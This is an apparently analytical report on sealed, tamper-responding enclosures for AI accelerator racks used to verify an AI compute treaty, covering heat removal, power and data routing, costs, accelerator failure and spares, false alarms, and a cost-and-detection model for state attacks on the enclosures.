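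### Getting the heat through the wall

The shortest route is through a thin barrier between the chip and its cold plate, the metal block through which the coolant flows. All the plumbing can then stay outside the enclosure. The barrier has to conduct heat very well, because the temperature difference across it is

Δ*T* = *PL* / (*kA*),

where *L* is its thickness, *k* is the conductivity of the material and *A* is the area through which the heat flows. Petrie and colleagues work this out for an accelerator that gives off 700 watts through a die of 820 square millimetres. Two centimetres of copper would make the chip about 42 °C hotter. One millimetre would add only about 2 °C, but an attacker could drill through it much more easily.

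Fitting sensors into such a barrier is also hard, because a mesh needs insulation between its tracks and most insulators conduct heat poorly. The cover that Immler and colleagues tested is only a quarter of a millimetre thick. If it conducted heat as well as the resin in Götte and Scheuermann's example, and the heat spread over a 5 cm square, the temperature difference across it at 1,200 watts would still be 120 °C, far too much for a chip whose coolant arrives at 45 °C. Plain copper with sensors around its edges might work for a single accelerator, but an attacker could then remove the cold plate and start work within millimetres of the chip.

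Air cooling needs much larger openings. To remove 120 kilowatts with air that warms by 10 °C, about 10 cubic metres of air would have to pass through the rack every second. Even at five metres a second, that air would need an inlet of two square metres and an outlet of the same size, each larger than the whole front of a typical rack. Air-cooled equipment also takes up more space. Nvidia says one system that used to fill six units of rack height fits into two with liquid cooling.

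Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal-coated foam, which would leave no straight path for a tool. A radio sensor could detect changes in the foam's shape. Petrie and colleagues expect that the air would need high pressure to get through. In MIRI's simpler design for its eight-rack enclosure, air, water and cables all enter through ducts with at least two right-angled bends. The bends stop a rigid drill or needle but might not stop a flexible one.

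A Blackwell rack may need some air openings even though it has liquid cooling. Nvidia describes its earlier liquid-cooled servers as hybrids that cool the main processors with cold plates and the other parts with moving air. If a tenth of a Blackwell rack's heat went into the air, the enclosure would have to let through a cubic metre of air every second. The Rubin generation has no fans and cools every component with liquid, so a Vera Rubin rack may be easier to seal than a Blackwell rack, although it gives off nearly twice as much heat.

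For a liquid-cooled rack, the obvious solution is to run the existing coolant pipes through the enclosure wall. This barely affects temperature or density, but it leaves two holes, each wide enough for an attacker to push a tool through after shutting off the flow and draining the pipe. Petrie and Aarne propose a protective layer inside the pipe that lets liquid through, as the foam does for air. The layer would resist the flow and could clog, so somebody would have to clean or replace it.

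MIRI proposes a gap in the pipe instead. The water would fall through open air into a transparent plastic tank inside the enclosure, where an inspector could see that nothing else ran through the line. But the water would lose its pressure as it fell, so the enclosure would need a pump to send it to the cold plates.

Another option is a closed loop, in which coolant circulates only within the enclosure and a heat exchanger at the wall passes its heat to a separate stream of water outside. The two liquids flow on opposite sides of thin metal plates without mixing. Data centres already use similar exchangers to separate the coolant in their servers from the building's water. An attacker who came in through the outer pipe would have to pierce a plate, which would let the liquids mix or change the pressure in the inner loop, and a sensor could detect either.

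The exchanger works only if the outer water is cooler than the inner coolant. If the difference is 5 °C, the data centre would have to provide water at 40 °C to supply the chips with coolant at 45 °C. Nvidia cites an industry estimate that raising the temperature of a chilling plant by one degree cuts the cost of cooling energy by about 4 percent. By that estimate, providing water 5 °C cooler would raise the cost by roughly a fifth in a data centre that relies on chillers. In a cool climate, where outdoor radiators are enough, the added cost might be small.

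A closed loop also puts pumps inside the boundary, where technicians can't easily reach them, and leaves little time to react to a fault. If the inner loop held 50 litres and the outer flow stopped, 120 kilowatts of heat would warm the coolant by 10 °C in about 17 seconds. The rack would have to cut its power almost at once, and the tamper sensors would have to distinguish this overheating from an attack. Even normal operation is hot for such sensors, since Rubin's incoming coolant can be 10 °C above the maximum operating temperature of IBM's 4765 security card.

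| Route for the heat | Cost in temperature or space | Opening it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Thin barrier under the cold plate | About 2 °C per millimetre of copper at 700 watts, with little room for sensors | None for coolant, but the attacker can get very close to the chip |
| Air through foam or angled ducts | Up to three times the height, and stronger fans | Up to several square metres |
| Coolant pipes through the wall | Almost none | Two pipes, each about 4 to 6 cm wide |
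| Closed loop with a heat exchanger | A few degrees, plus space for pumps | None unless someone pierces the exchanger |

In 2024, Petrie and colleagues thought that designers could probably adapt secure enclosures to an accelerator's heat, but that specific designs still needed thermal calculations. The figures above suggest that water can remove the heat of a whole rack, and a closed loop looks the most promising if the enclosure has to respond to tampering. It is less clear whether sensors would stay reliable next to so much heat and moving liquid. The published radio tests used ordinary computers, which give off far less heat than an AI rack.

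### Bringing in the electricity

Power is voltage multiplied by current, so delivering the same power at a lower voltage requires a larger current and thicker conductors. Nvidia's racks now distribute electricity internally at 54 volts, so 227 kilowatts requires about 4,200 amperes. Nvidia calculates that a one-megawatt rack at that voltage would need up to 200 kilograms of copper bars. The 54-volt wiring should therefore stay inside the enclosure.

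The cables that enter from outside carry alternating current, commonly at 415 volts. Up to eight shelves of power supplies in the rack convert it to 54 volts. MIRI assumes that an eight-rack pod has 64 supply cables, each of which needs an opening in the wall and a filter. The filter lets the supply current through but weakens faster electrical signals. Götte and Scheuermann would put the filters just inside the security mesh, so an attacker would have to breach the mesh to reach them.

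Nvidia now plans to supply racks with direct current at 800 volts. Each rack would receive power through two-conductor feeds, and the conversion from alternating current would happen outside the rack. A 227-kilowatt rack would draw about 284 amperes. Nvidia says a conductor of a given size can carry 85 percent more power this way than with alternating current at 415 volts. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Moves 800 VDC Power Architecture from Concept to Production* identifies the Vera Rubin NVL72 as the main system behind the new design. Nvidia expects full-scale production of 800-volt data centres in 2027.

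This change would suit a sealed rack. If each rack took one or two feeds, an eight-rack enclosure would have 8 or 16 feeds to protect instead of 64 cables, although each filter would have to handle more current. A solid copper bar set in an insulating block could carry the current through the wall without leaving a gap. The power supplies that convert alternating current would also be outside, where technicians could replace them without opening the enclosure. Nvidia expects maintenance costs to fall by up to 70 percent, because fewer power supplies would fail and repairs would take less labour.

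However, the Prover would control the equipment that produces the 800 volts, so the enclosure would still need its own voltage sensors and battery.

### Carrying the data

Most of a rack's traffic stays inside the enclosure. In a Vera Rubin NVL72, the NVLink connections between accelerators carry up to 216 trillion bytes a second, while the network connections to other equipment carry up to 32.4 trillion, counting both directions. The network connections are still equivalent to 162 optical links through the enclosure wall, each carrying 800 billion bits a second in each direction.

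An optical fibre is less than a millimetre thick, so it needs only a small opening. But hundreds of fibres in one duct would be difficult to inspect, and a thin tool could fit through the gaps between them. Connectors built into the wall would close those gaps, but an inspector would still have to check that every connector had a declared purpose.

In MIRI's strictest version, no fibre from the Prover's equipment passes through the wall. A receiver at the boundary turns the light into an electrical signal, and a laser that the Verifier controls retransmits the signal as new light. The cost depends on what the rack does. If an enclosure contains everything needed to run a trained model, a few converters, each handling 200 or 400 billion bits a second, may be enough. The fastest links, between the accelerators and to storage, stay inside and need no changes.

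The faster converters for large training runs sell for hundreds of dollars each. MIRI says the hundreds of converters in each pod would cost less than 10% of the servers' price. A Verifier could save money by leaving the fibres intact and using one optical sensor to check many of them in random order. The sensor would monitor each fibre only part of the time, so this version relies more on the Prover's fear of being caught.

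MIRI calculates that a one-millimetre wall of mild steel is enough to block radio signals at the frequencies that matter most, so a shielded enclosure leaks at its doors and openings. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for shielded racks that meet NSA 94-106, a US National Security Agency specification. The standard also requires ventilation, power and other services to enter the surrounding secure room without weakening its perimeter.

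According to MIRI, some enclosures designed to meet NSA 94-106 reduce radio signals by 100 decibels, to a ten-billionth of their original power. MIRI considers this difficult to achieve around a pod, which needs airflow, heavy cables and many fibres. MIRI's design accepts weaker shielding and compensates with jammers and sensors. A pod that met the NSA specification would probably cost more.

### What an enclosure costs

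MIRI estimates that the parts for its eight-rack enclosure would cost between $35,000 and $150,000, or roughly $4,400 to $19,000 per rack. It assumes that each rack costs $4 million, so the parts would add about 0.1 to 0.5 percent to the racks' total cost of $32 million.

The steel accounts for very little of this cost. The enclosure needs about 68 square metres of sheet one millimetre thick, which weighs 534 kilograms and costs $310 to $445 before cutting and welding. The power filters probably cost the most. Manufacturers now make them largely by hand and to order, so MIRI found it hard to predict their price in mass production. For the low end of its range, it doubled the total cost of a filter's main components to allow for assembly and testing. The whole estimate assumes worldwide production, and a prototype could cost much more per rack. MIRI describes the estimate as work in progress.

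At these prices, the Verifier gets a shielded metal enclosure that depends on inspections and has no tamper response. The estimate also excludes guards, whom MIRI considers necessary, and equipment destroyed during inspections. If inspectors took apart ten racks to look for hidden devices, they could ruin up to $40 million of hardware each time, more than the eight racks in one enclosure cost.

For training, the optical converters could also cost more than everything else in the estimate. At one percent of the price of eight racks, they would cost $320,000, more than twice the top of MIRI's range. The low figures therefore apply best to pods that only run trained models.

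Existing cooling equipment provides a rough price comparison. TechRadar's *Got a spare USD50,000?* reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that the liquid-cooling parts cost $49,860 in one rack of Nvidia's GB300, a later Blackwell model, and about $55,710 in a Vera Rubin rack. If a closed loop doubled the cost of the cooling parts in a Vera Rubin rack, it would add about 1.4 percent to the cost of a $4 million rack. That is several times the cost of MIRI's enclosure but still small compared with the cost of the accelerators.

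Tamper-responding servers exist. HashiCorp's *Private Machines* describes the ENFORCER SRX1, made by the company of that name, as the first cloud-ready server with a level 4 certificate under FIPS 140-2. NIST's *Certificate #3932* covers another level 4 enclosure, the ENFORCER R1. Both products show that a level 4 boundary can surround more than an expansion card. But they protect keys and ordinary computing, and their designs may not work for equipment that gives off more than 100 kilowatts of heat.

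We found no public price for either product, for comparable HSMs, or for a tamper-responding enclosure around an AI rack. Lenovo's *ThinkEdge SE360 V2 Edge Server* lists a small computer with "physical tamper protection" from $3,010. That price covers the whole machine, which is built for places such as shops and factories, and there is no evidence that its protection is as strong as an HSM's.

In 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported that the flexHEG project was trying to build a prototype for less than $5,000 per unit, with most of that going to the AI processor. The remaining parts would therefore cost less than $2,500 per unit. For 72 accelerators, that is at most $180,000, or 4.5 percent of the price of a $4 million rack. The prototype was not meant to meet all of the project's security requirements, so a finished product could cost considerably more.

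No price is available, but we can still estimate how much extra cost would be acceptable under a treaty. Petrie and Aarne guess 1 to 2 percent in ordinary circumstances ($40,000 to $80,000 for a $4 million rack), 5 percent if regulations required it ($200,000), and 20 percent with strong political support ($800,000). Even the lowest of these limits is at least twice the top of MIRI's range.

A sensing wall could use up much of that budget. Covering MIRI's 68 square metres would take about 3,500 of the small PUF covers that Immler and colleagues tested. Götte and Scheuermann point out that such covers need expensive analogue monitoring circuits. Each cover and its share of the electronics could cost no more than about $90 to stay within 1 percent of the price of the eight racks, or about $460 to stay within 5 percent.

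The budget would also have to cover seams, sensors at every pipe and cable, backup batteries, and a way to disable each accelerator. Mass production might make this affordable, but the development and certification costs would come first. A builder would also have to allow for false alarms, because one that destroyed a rack would cost as much as the enclosures for hundreds of racks at MIRI's highest estimate.

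## What happens when a part inside a sealed rack fails?

An inspector would prefer that nobody open an enclosure after its first inspection, because every opening is a chance to tamper with the contents. But accelerators break, and in an ordinary data centre technicians replace them. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that the more accelerators an enclosure holds, the more likely it is that one will need repair. They see two ways for a large enclosure to stay shut. Either failures that need repair are extremely rare, or the enclosure starts with spare accelerators, as solid-state drives start with spare memory.

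Suppose each accelerator has a 5 percent chance of needing replacement in a year, and failures are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* accelerators needs replacing within the year is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 5 percent for an enclosure around one accelerator, 34 percent for a server with eight, and 97.5 percent for a rack of 72. On average, the rack would lose an accelerator about every 14 weeks, and MIRI's eight-rack enclosure would lose one every 12 days.

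### Faults that a restart cures

Most faults don't require anyone to touch the hardware. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 accelerators that had 17 failures in 55 days. Five were errors in the NVLink connections, which Nvidia recommends fixing by resetting the accelerator. Two were memory errors that required only restarting the job. In two others, an accelerator lost its internal connection to the server, which required a reboot.

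*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in the incidents from 778,135 training jobs over three months. Accelerator memory errors made up 0.3 percent of incidents and unavailable accelerators 0.1 percent, while 17 percent occurred because engineers deliberately stopped a job to change its code or data. The true share of hardware faults is higher, because the largest category, a general class of software errors, can conceal broken memory.

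Training jobs regularly save their progress, so a restart loses only the work since the last save. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* estimates that a model the size of the largest Llama 3 could be trained on about 70 million accelerators before saving and recovery took more resources than training. Meta's engineers found that restarts take up a much larger share of the job. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report that a job on 100,000 accelerators would fail every 18 minutes and take up to ten minutes to restart, so it would do useful work only 44 percent of the time. Their method restarts only the group of accelerators with the fault while the others continue, which raises the figure to 80 percent.

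A sealed rack can therefore cope with most faults if its owner can reset accelerators and reboot trays from outside. The tamper sensors have to stay on during a reboot, and the resulting change in voltage or temperature must not trigger them. Some faults would still need a technician. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, explain that an accelerator often loses its connection because a contact is loose or has been damaged by repeated heating and cooling. Nobody could push the accelerator back into place while the rack stayed sealed.

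### How often accelerators need replacing

Operators mostly publish counts of interruptions, not replacements, so checking the 5 percent rate requires indirect evidence. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a job on about 32,000 accelerators. If each server holds eight accelerators, that is about 10 interruptions a year for every 100 accelerators. Faults in the accelerators' own memory, circuits and sensors caused 32 percent of the interruptions, or 3.3 a year per 100 accelerators. Including all of another category, which mixes accelerators with storage drives, raises the figure to 5.2. Some of these accelerators probably recovered without replacement, so 5 percent looks reasonable but perhaps a little high.

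Lablup describes replacing one accelerator whose memory had substituted spare rows for 254 faulty ones in 55 days, until the server no longer recognised the accelerator. If that was the only replacement among the 504 accelerators, the yearly rate was 1.3 percent, but a single case is compatible with any rate from almost zero to about 7 percent.

*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a worse hardware failure rate at IBM of 2 to 5 percent a month, and many of those failures needed repair by the vendor. If that rate refers to servers with eight accelerators, it equals 3 to 7.5 failures a year per 100 accelerators, although some of those failures would be in other parts.

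Failure rates can vary widely, as older hardware shows. Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3 had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 accelerators. That is about 17 a year per 100 accelerators, compared with 10 in Meta's later job. In the Titan supercomputer, which ran from 2012 to 2019, accelerators lasted only about 2.8 years on average, according to *GATE* (2025). At that rate, more than half the accelerators in a sealed rack would fail within three years. Many of Titan's replacements lasted longer, which suggests that the original accelerators had a defect. A treaty could face the same problem if one generation of accelerators had a hidden defect.

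The owner can reduce the failure rate by testing accelerators before sealing them in, because faults cluster in a few machines. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times a server was left out of a large job. On Delta, the academic system that Cui and colleagues studied, a single accelerator produced 99 percent of one serious type of memory error. Most errors of that type appeared during the testing phase.

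Ma, Pei and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Predict, Prioritize* that nobody can reliably predict when an accelerator will fail, but that past failures indicate which servers are most at risk. The 5 percent of servers that their system ranked as riskiest had 64 percent of the later failures. If an owner kept those servers out of sealed racks, the rest would fail at about 38 percent of the average rate, so a 5 percent yearly rate would fall to 1.9 percent. This estimate is optimistic over three years, because the ranking depends on continually updated records and a server's condition can change.

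Testing also has limits. Patel and Nishball reported in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (August 2025) that the copper NVLink connections at the back of Blackwell racks were still unreliable after a long trial period, and that the tools for diagnosing them were poor.

### How many spares a rack would need

At a 5 percent yearly rate, an accelerator has a 0.95³ = 0.857 chance of surviving three years. A rack of 72 would therefore lose about ten. Some racks would be unlucky, so an owner who promises a certain capacity needs a margin. The chance of at most *k* failures is

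P(*X* ≤ *k*) = Σ C(72, *i*) × 0.143^*i* × 0.857^(72−*i*), for *i* from 0 to *k*,

where C(72, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* accelerators from 72. The table gives the results for several failure rates, with no repairs.

| Yearly replacement rate | Average number lost after three years | Number still working, with at least 95% confidence | Computing power lost, averaged over three years |
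|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 67 | 1.5% |
| 2% | 4 | 64 | 3% |
| 5% | 10 | 57 | 7% |
| 10% | 20 | 46 | 14% |

The rack would have to start with 90 accelerators to have a 95 percent chance of still having 72 working after three years at the 5 percent failure rate. If the price rose in proportion, the 18 spares would add $1 million to a $4 million rack. That 25 percent increase is more than Petrie and Aarne think developers would accept, even with strong political support. The NVL72 also has no room for the spares, so somebody would have to design a larger rack.

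It would be cheaper to use all 72 accelerators from the start and let the rack lose capacity as they fail. The owner would lose an average of 7 percent of the rack's computing power over three years, worth about $290,000. That is still more than the 5 percent burden that Petrie and Aarne suggest regulation could justify, but a 2 percent failure rate would reduce the loss to 3 percent.

Ordinary data centres can keep fewer spares than sealed racks because they return repaired machines to service, while each accelerator that breaks in a sealed rack uses up a spare permanently. Experienced cloud providers keep 2 to 6 percent of their servers in reserve, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Lablup's cluster had three spares for 60 working servers, and that was sometimes too few.

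### Running with fewer accelerators

The surviving accelerators are useful only if the software can work without the failed ones. Large training jobs often split each layer of a model among a fixed number of closely connected accelerators, a method called tensor parallelism. If one accelerator in the group fails, the whole group may stop. Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* that with groups of 64, the failure of 0.1 percent of a cluster's accelerators can make 6 percent of the cluster unavailable.

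A rack of 72 accelerators could run one group of 64 and keep eight in reserve. At a 5 percent failure rate, it would have only a 28 percent chance of still filling that group after three years. Arfeen and colleagues propose letting a damaged group continue with fewer members, such as 62, and giving it less work. In their simulations, this reduced the cluster's output by at most 3 percent. The loss fell below 1 percent if the surviving members could draw extra power to catch up, but that would require a rack with better power delivery and cooling.

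Those simulations assumed that technicians replaced broken hardware in three to five days. With five-day repairs and a 5 percent yearly failure rate, about 0.07 percent of accelerators are out of service at any time. In a fleet of sealed racks without repairs, the share would reach 14 percent after three years. The method would probably still help, but the published losses don't apply to a fleet with that many failures.

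It is easier to run a trained model on a rack that is losing accelerators. *FailSafe* (2025) describes software that redistributes a model across the remaining accelerators after each failure and keeps running it. The software was written for servers with eight accelerators, and its tests included a simulated series of failures across 64 accelerators.

How easily a spare can replace a broken accelerator also depends on how the accelerators are connected. Petrie and Aarne expect this to be simpler in a rack like the NVL72, where every accelerator connects to central switches, than in Google's TPU systems, where the accelerators form a grid and pass data through their neighbours. In a switched rack, any working accelerator can take the place of a broken one. In a grid of 64 accelerators arranged as a 4 × 4 × 4 cube, one failure leaves 63 working, but the largest complete block without the broken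 one has at most 48. A job that needs a complete block therefore leaves at least 15 working accelerators unused.

### Pumps, switches and power supplies

Spare accelerators don't help if a shared part fails. Google Cloud's *A developer’s guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale* warns that problems in NVL72 racks can affect several connected trays at once.

*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from Alibaba, where 0.051 percent of the switches that connect racks to the network had a critical error or crash each month. If the nine NVLink switches in a sealed rack were equally reliable, the chance of at least one such fault in three years would be about 15 percent. A restart would probably fix some of these faults, but a permanent one could slow down all 72 accelerators. Alibaba's network links failed at a rate of 0.057 percent a month, so a rack with 72 such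 links would average one or two link failures in three years.

A failed pump is more urgent, because the coolant in a closed loop can overheat within seconds. Duplicate pumps are a good solution. If each pump has a 5 percent chance of failing each year, a rack with one pump has a 14 percent chance of losing its cooling within three years. With two pumps, either of which can carry the full flow, the chance falls to 2 percent.

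The designer can also leave some parts outside the enclosure, where technicians can reach them. Power supplies are the easiest to move outside, especially in data centres that adopt Nvidia's 800-volt design. Storage can also go outside if the rack encrypts everything it saves. But this would avoid opening the enclosure for only a minority of repairs. In Meta's job, storage drives, network switches, cables and cooling together caused about 10 percent of interruptions, while the accelerators themselves caused at least 32 percent. Network cards also fail, and they have to stay inside in the flexHEG designs where they contain the guarantee processor.

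### Opening the rack under supervision

The alternative to spares is to repair the rack while inspectors watch. A data centre with 100,000 accelerators has about 1,400 racks of 72. At the 5 percent rate, opening a rack after every failure would mean about 14 openings a day. If the owner waited until eight accelerators in a rack had failed, each rack would be opened about once every 2.3 years. The data centre would have about 12 openings a week, which a small resident team could probably supervise.

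The lost computing time is cheap. A $4 million rack that lasts three years costs about $3,650 a day, so even a full day's repair costs less than 0.1 percent of its price. The difficult part is making sure that the rack is as trustworthy afterwards as it was before. A repair might go as follows:

1. The rack erases its keys and any model data, so that inspectors can't learn the owner's secrets.
2. Inspectors check the wall and seals for signs of an earlier intrusion before anyone opens the door.
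3. The owner's technicians replace the broken parts on camera. An inspector picks the new parts at random from a stock that both sides have examined, so the owner can't choose where to put a doctored one.
4. The technicians close the rack. The sensors record new reference measurements, and both sides authorise new keys.

The last step depends on the kind of wall. A radio system can record a new reference, but if the repair damages a cover whose physical features supply the key, the rack needs a new cover. The new accelerators also have to be authorised without delay. After one hardware replacement in Lablup's cluster, nobody renewed the accelerators' software licences, and the affected servers couldn't rejoin the training job for hours. The operators solved this with licences that could move between machines. That wouldn't work for a treaty's security keys, because they have to identify particular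 accelerators.

Inspectors would need to watch broken accelerators as closely as new ones. In this data centre, about 5,000 broken ones would leave the racks each year, more than twice as many accelerators as DeepSeek used to train V3. An owner who wanted unsupervised accelerators could report healthy ones as broken or repair broken ones elsewhere. Inspectors would have to see the old parts destroyed or lock them in sealed storage. Relying on spares avoids this problem because dead accelerators stay inside the rack.

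States that won't allow foreign inspectors into their data centres could send sealed racks to a joint facility for repair, much as Harack and colleagues propose for data centres in shipping containers. If the trip and repair took two weeks, the lost computing time would cost about $51,000 per rack, or 1.3 percent of the rack's price, excluding transport. If each rack made one trip every 2.3 years, slightly under 2 percent of the racks would be away at any time. The journey would also raise the same battery and vibration problems as delivering an HSM.

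Enclosures around single accelerators are much easier to maintain. A technician can swap the whole sealed unit for another without opening either, although somebody still has to account for the old one.

### The price of a false alarm

Petrie and Aarne list rare false positives among their design goals but don't say how rare. For a response that permanently disables the accelerators, the limit depends on how much the parties are willing to lose. Suppose they accept losing an average of $40,000 per rack, or 1 percent of its $4 million price, to false alarms over three years. Because one false alarm destroys the whole rack, the chance of one in those three years can't exceed 1 percent, or one false alarm per 300 rack-years (300 racks running for one year, for example). At that rate, the 1,400-rack data centre would still lose a rack about every 11 weeks.

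Many more false alarms are acceptable if the response is reversible. The table uses the same 1 percent limit and counts only the lost use of the rack, not the cost of inspections.

| Response | Loss per false alarm | Acceptable frequency for one rack |
|---|---|---|
| Pause for an hour | $150 | Every 4 days |
| Erase the keys and wait five days for an inspector | $18,000 | Every 16 months |
| Erase the keys and send the rack away for two weeks | $51,000 | Every 4 years |
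| Disable all the accelerators permanently | $4 million | Every 300 years |

If a rack pauses during a large training job, thousands of accelerators elsewhere may also stop, so the first row understates the loss in that case.

Even with no false alarms, testers would need about 900 rack-years of operation to be 95 percent confident that a sensor system meets the strictest limit, which is less than one false alarm per 300 rack-years. Staat and colleagues' ten-day radio test covers a tiny fraction of that. A treaty's builders could collect the evidence more safely by fitting sensors to 300 working racks, leaving the destructive circuits disconnected, and counting the alarms for three years.

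Designers could make false alarms rarer by requiring two different sensors to agree before anything irreversible happens, but an attacker would then need to defeat only one of them. The independent triggers that Petrie and Aarne recommend avoid this weakness but allow more false alarms. If a rack with 100 such triggers is to have no more than one false alarm in 300 years, each trigger can cause no more than one in 30,000 years.

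One possible compromise is a staged response, in which the first alarm erases the keys and stops the accelerators, and permanent damage follows only if a second sensor confirms the intrusion. This works against a covert adversary, who would have to explain the stopped rack to an inspector. It is riskier against an overt adversary, who could use the delay to disable the destructive circuit. The parties to a treaty that relies on hardware to restrain a state after it withdraws may therefore have to accept some losses from false alarms.

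### Setting off the alarm on purpose

Saboteurs could also exploit a destructive response. Anyone who can set off the intrusion sensors, perhaps by shaking the building, cutting its power or transmitting radio noise, can destroy a rack without entering it. If one signal could trigger all 1,400 racks in the data centre, it would destroy about $5.6 billion of equipment. A rival that helped design the enclosure might plant such a trigger. A government could reasonably refuse to install enclosures for this reason alone, even if it intended to comply with the treaty.

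One defence is to base each response on how many racks its trigger can affect at once. Vibration, radio noise and power cuts can affect many racks, so they should cause only a reversible response. A cut in the mesh usually means that somebody is standing at that rack, so it is a safer trigger for permanent damage. But if power cuts cause only a reversible response, a state leaving the treaty could switch off the power and wait for the batteries to run out.

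The system that decides on the response could also be compromised. Petrie and Aarne suggest using several guarantee processors from different manufacturers to guard against back doors, but note that one compromised processor might then sabotage the chip. With three processors, the system could follow the majority, so one compromised processor could not destroy the rack or prevent a justified response on its own.

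The owner may also have reasons to trigger the alarm. A state that expects an inspection could destroy a rack that holds evidence of forbidden work and blame a faulty sensor. The Verifier would still have any hashes it had already received, but not the data needed to check them. The owner could also cause harmless alarms every few weeks until the inspectors stop taking them seriously, then open a rack during the next one. Inspectors can counter this by examining the rack after every alarm, which is practical only if accidental false alarms are rare.

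## How much harder does an enclosure make a state's attack?

Sealed racks lose accelerators, need supervised repairs and can destroy themselves by mistake. The parties to a treaty would accept these drawbacks only if enclosures made cheating much harder. A simple model shows how the number of accelerators in an enclosure affects the cost of an attack and the chance that somebody notices it.

### What it costs to free an accelerator

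Suppose a state wants to free *K* accelerators from supervision, and each enclosure holds *N* of them. The state spends *F* to develop a method of attack and then *c* on each enclosure it breaches. It has to breach *K*/*N* enclosures, so the cost per accelerator is

*F*/*K* + *c*/*N*.

Security evaluators already separate the effort of developing an attack from the effort of repeating it. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, divides an attack into two phases. In the first, the attacker develops the method and writes step-by-step instructions. In the second, a different attacker follows them on another unit, sometimes with less time and skill. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO L1+ Application of Attack Potential* (2021), a guide from an industry group that sets login standards, says the first phase generally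 takes most of the attacker's resources and skill.

A high development cost therefore protects mainly against small violations. A billion-dollar project, like the one Petrie's off-switches are meant to resist, would cost about $139,000 per accelerator if it freed the 7,200 accelerators in 100 NVL72 racks, but $10,000 each if it freed all 100,000 in a large data centre. At $4 million a rack, accelerators cost about $56,000 each to buy, including their share of the other equipment. A state that could buy unsupervised accelerators at that price wouldn't pay more than that for each one it freed by breaking into an enclosure.

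The cost of each breach has to be high enough to deter larger violations. Suppose breaching an enclosure around a single accelerator costs $10,000. Freeing 7,200 accelerators would then cost $72 million, not counting the cost of developing the attack. If each enclosure instead held a rack of 72 accelerators, the state would need only 100 breaches, so each would have to cost $720,000 to make the total the same. A rack enclosure therefore makes repeated attacks more expensive only if breaching it costs more than 72 times as much as breaching a single-accelerator enclosure.

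Labour costs alone don't support Ansari's claim that laboratory attacks on chips don't scale. If skilled work costs $100 an hour, a technician could spend about 14 weeks on a chip before the labour cost as much as the accelerator. At one week per chip, 144 people could attack 7,200 chips in a year, for about $29 million in labour. A state's security services could probably find that many people, though the state would also have to pay for equipment and ruined chips.

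Petrie's distributed off-switches would change this calculation because an attacker would have to make more than 5,000 edits per chip. A technician would have to average less than seven minutes per edit to finish one chip in 14 weeks. The right chip design can therefore make each breach very expensive, even without an enclosure.

Failed attempts add to the cost if the enclosure destroys its contents. If a fraction *s* of attempts succeeds and each failure destroys every accelerator inside, the state loses on average (1 − *s*)/*s* accelerators for each one it frees, whatever the size of the enclosure. At a 90 percent success rate, it would lose 800 accelerators, worth about $44 million, while freeing 7,200. At 50 percent, it would lose as many as it freed. These losses matter most when a state breaks the treaty openly, because it no longer worries about detection.

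### The chance that somebody notices

A covert adversary also has to consider the risk of exposure. If each breach has an independent probability *q* of detection, the chance that the other parties detect at least one is

1 − (1 − *q*)^(*K*/*N*).

The table applies this to a state that wants 7,200 accelerators, about three and a half times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3.

| Enclosure | Breaches needed | Overall chance of detection if *q* is 0.01% | *q* needed for a 51% overall chance |
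|---|---|---|---|
| One accelerator | 7,200 | 51% | 0.01% |
| Tray of 4 | 1,800 | 16% | 0.04% |
| Rack of 72 | 100 | 1% | 0.72% |
| Eight racks | 13 | 0.1% | 5.4% |
| Whole data centre | 1 | 0.01% | 51% |

With single-accelerator enclosures, even a one-in-10,000 chance of noticing each breach gives about a 50% chance of exposing the state. Rack enclosures need a detection rate per breach about 72 times as high to give the same chance of exposure.

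The difference is also large for a state that chooses how much to cheat. If it accepts a 10 percent risk of exposure and *q* is 0.01 percent, it can free about 1,050 accelerators from single-accelerator enclosures. It can free more than 75,000 from rack enclosures if those are no better at revealing a breach.

But enclosure size matters only for a certain range of detection rates. To have a 90 percent chance of exposing the theft of 7,200 accelerators, the parties need to detect about 0.03 percent of breaches with single-accelerator enclosures and 2.3 percent with racks. Above 2.3 percent, both sizes work well. At 0.001 percent, the chance of exposing the theft is only 7 percent with single-accelerator enclosures and 0.1 percent with racks, so neither would deter a determined state.

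Detecting 2.3 percent of breaches is a modest target for a rack, and it would bring an attacker's overall risk of detection to 90 percent. The better of Staat and colleagues' two radios detected a needle at almost every hole in the well-covered part of a server. A state that was as easy to detect as that needle would probably fail on its first attempt, whatever the size of the enclosure. But a state would prepare much more carefully, and nobody has published a detection rate for such an attacker.

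### Is a rack 72 times as hard to breach?

A rack has room for several kinds of sensor and their batteries, but adding more sensors of the same quality is an inefficient way to reach the target. If one layer of sensors has a 0.01 percent chance of detecting a breach, reaching 0.72 percent would take about 72 independent layers. The rack needs at least one sensor that is much better than any that fits around a single accelerator.

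Several sensors can also make the attack method harder to develop. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests protections that check each other and can trigger each other's responses. An attacker then has to defeat the whole system at once, rather than study each protection separately.

A larger enclosure also has less wall per accelerator. If two enclosures have the same shape and equipment density, one with 72 times the volume has only about 17 times the surface area, so for the same budget per accelerator its builder could spend about four times as much on each square metre of wall. Ansari makes the related point that a builder can concentrate an enclosure's defences in one perimeter, whereas on a chip, Petrie's allowance of 40,000 transistors for each off-switch block looks barely sufficient once the block needs protection against power measurements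 and voltage disturbances.

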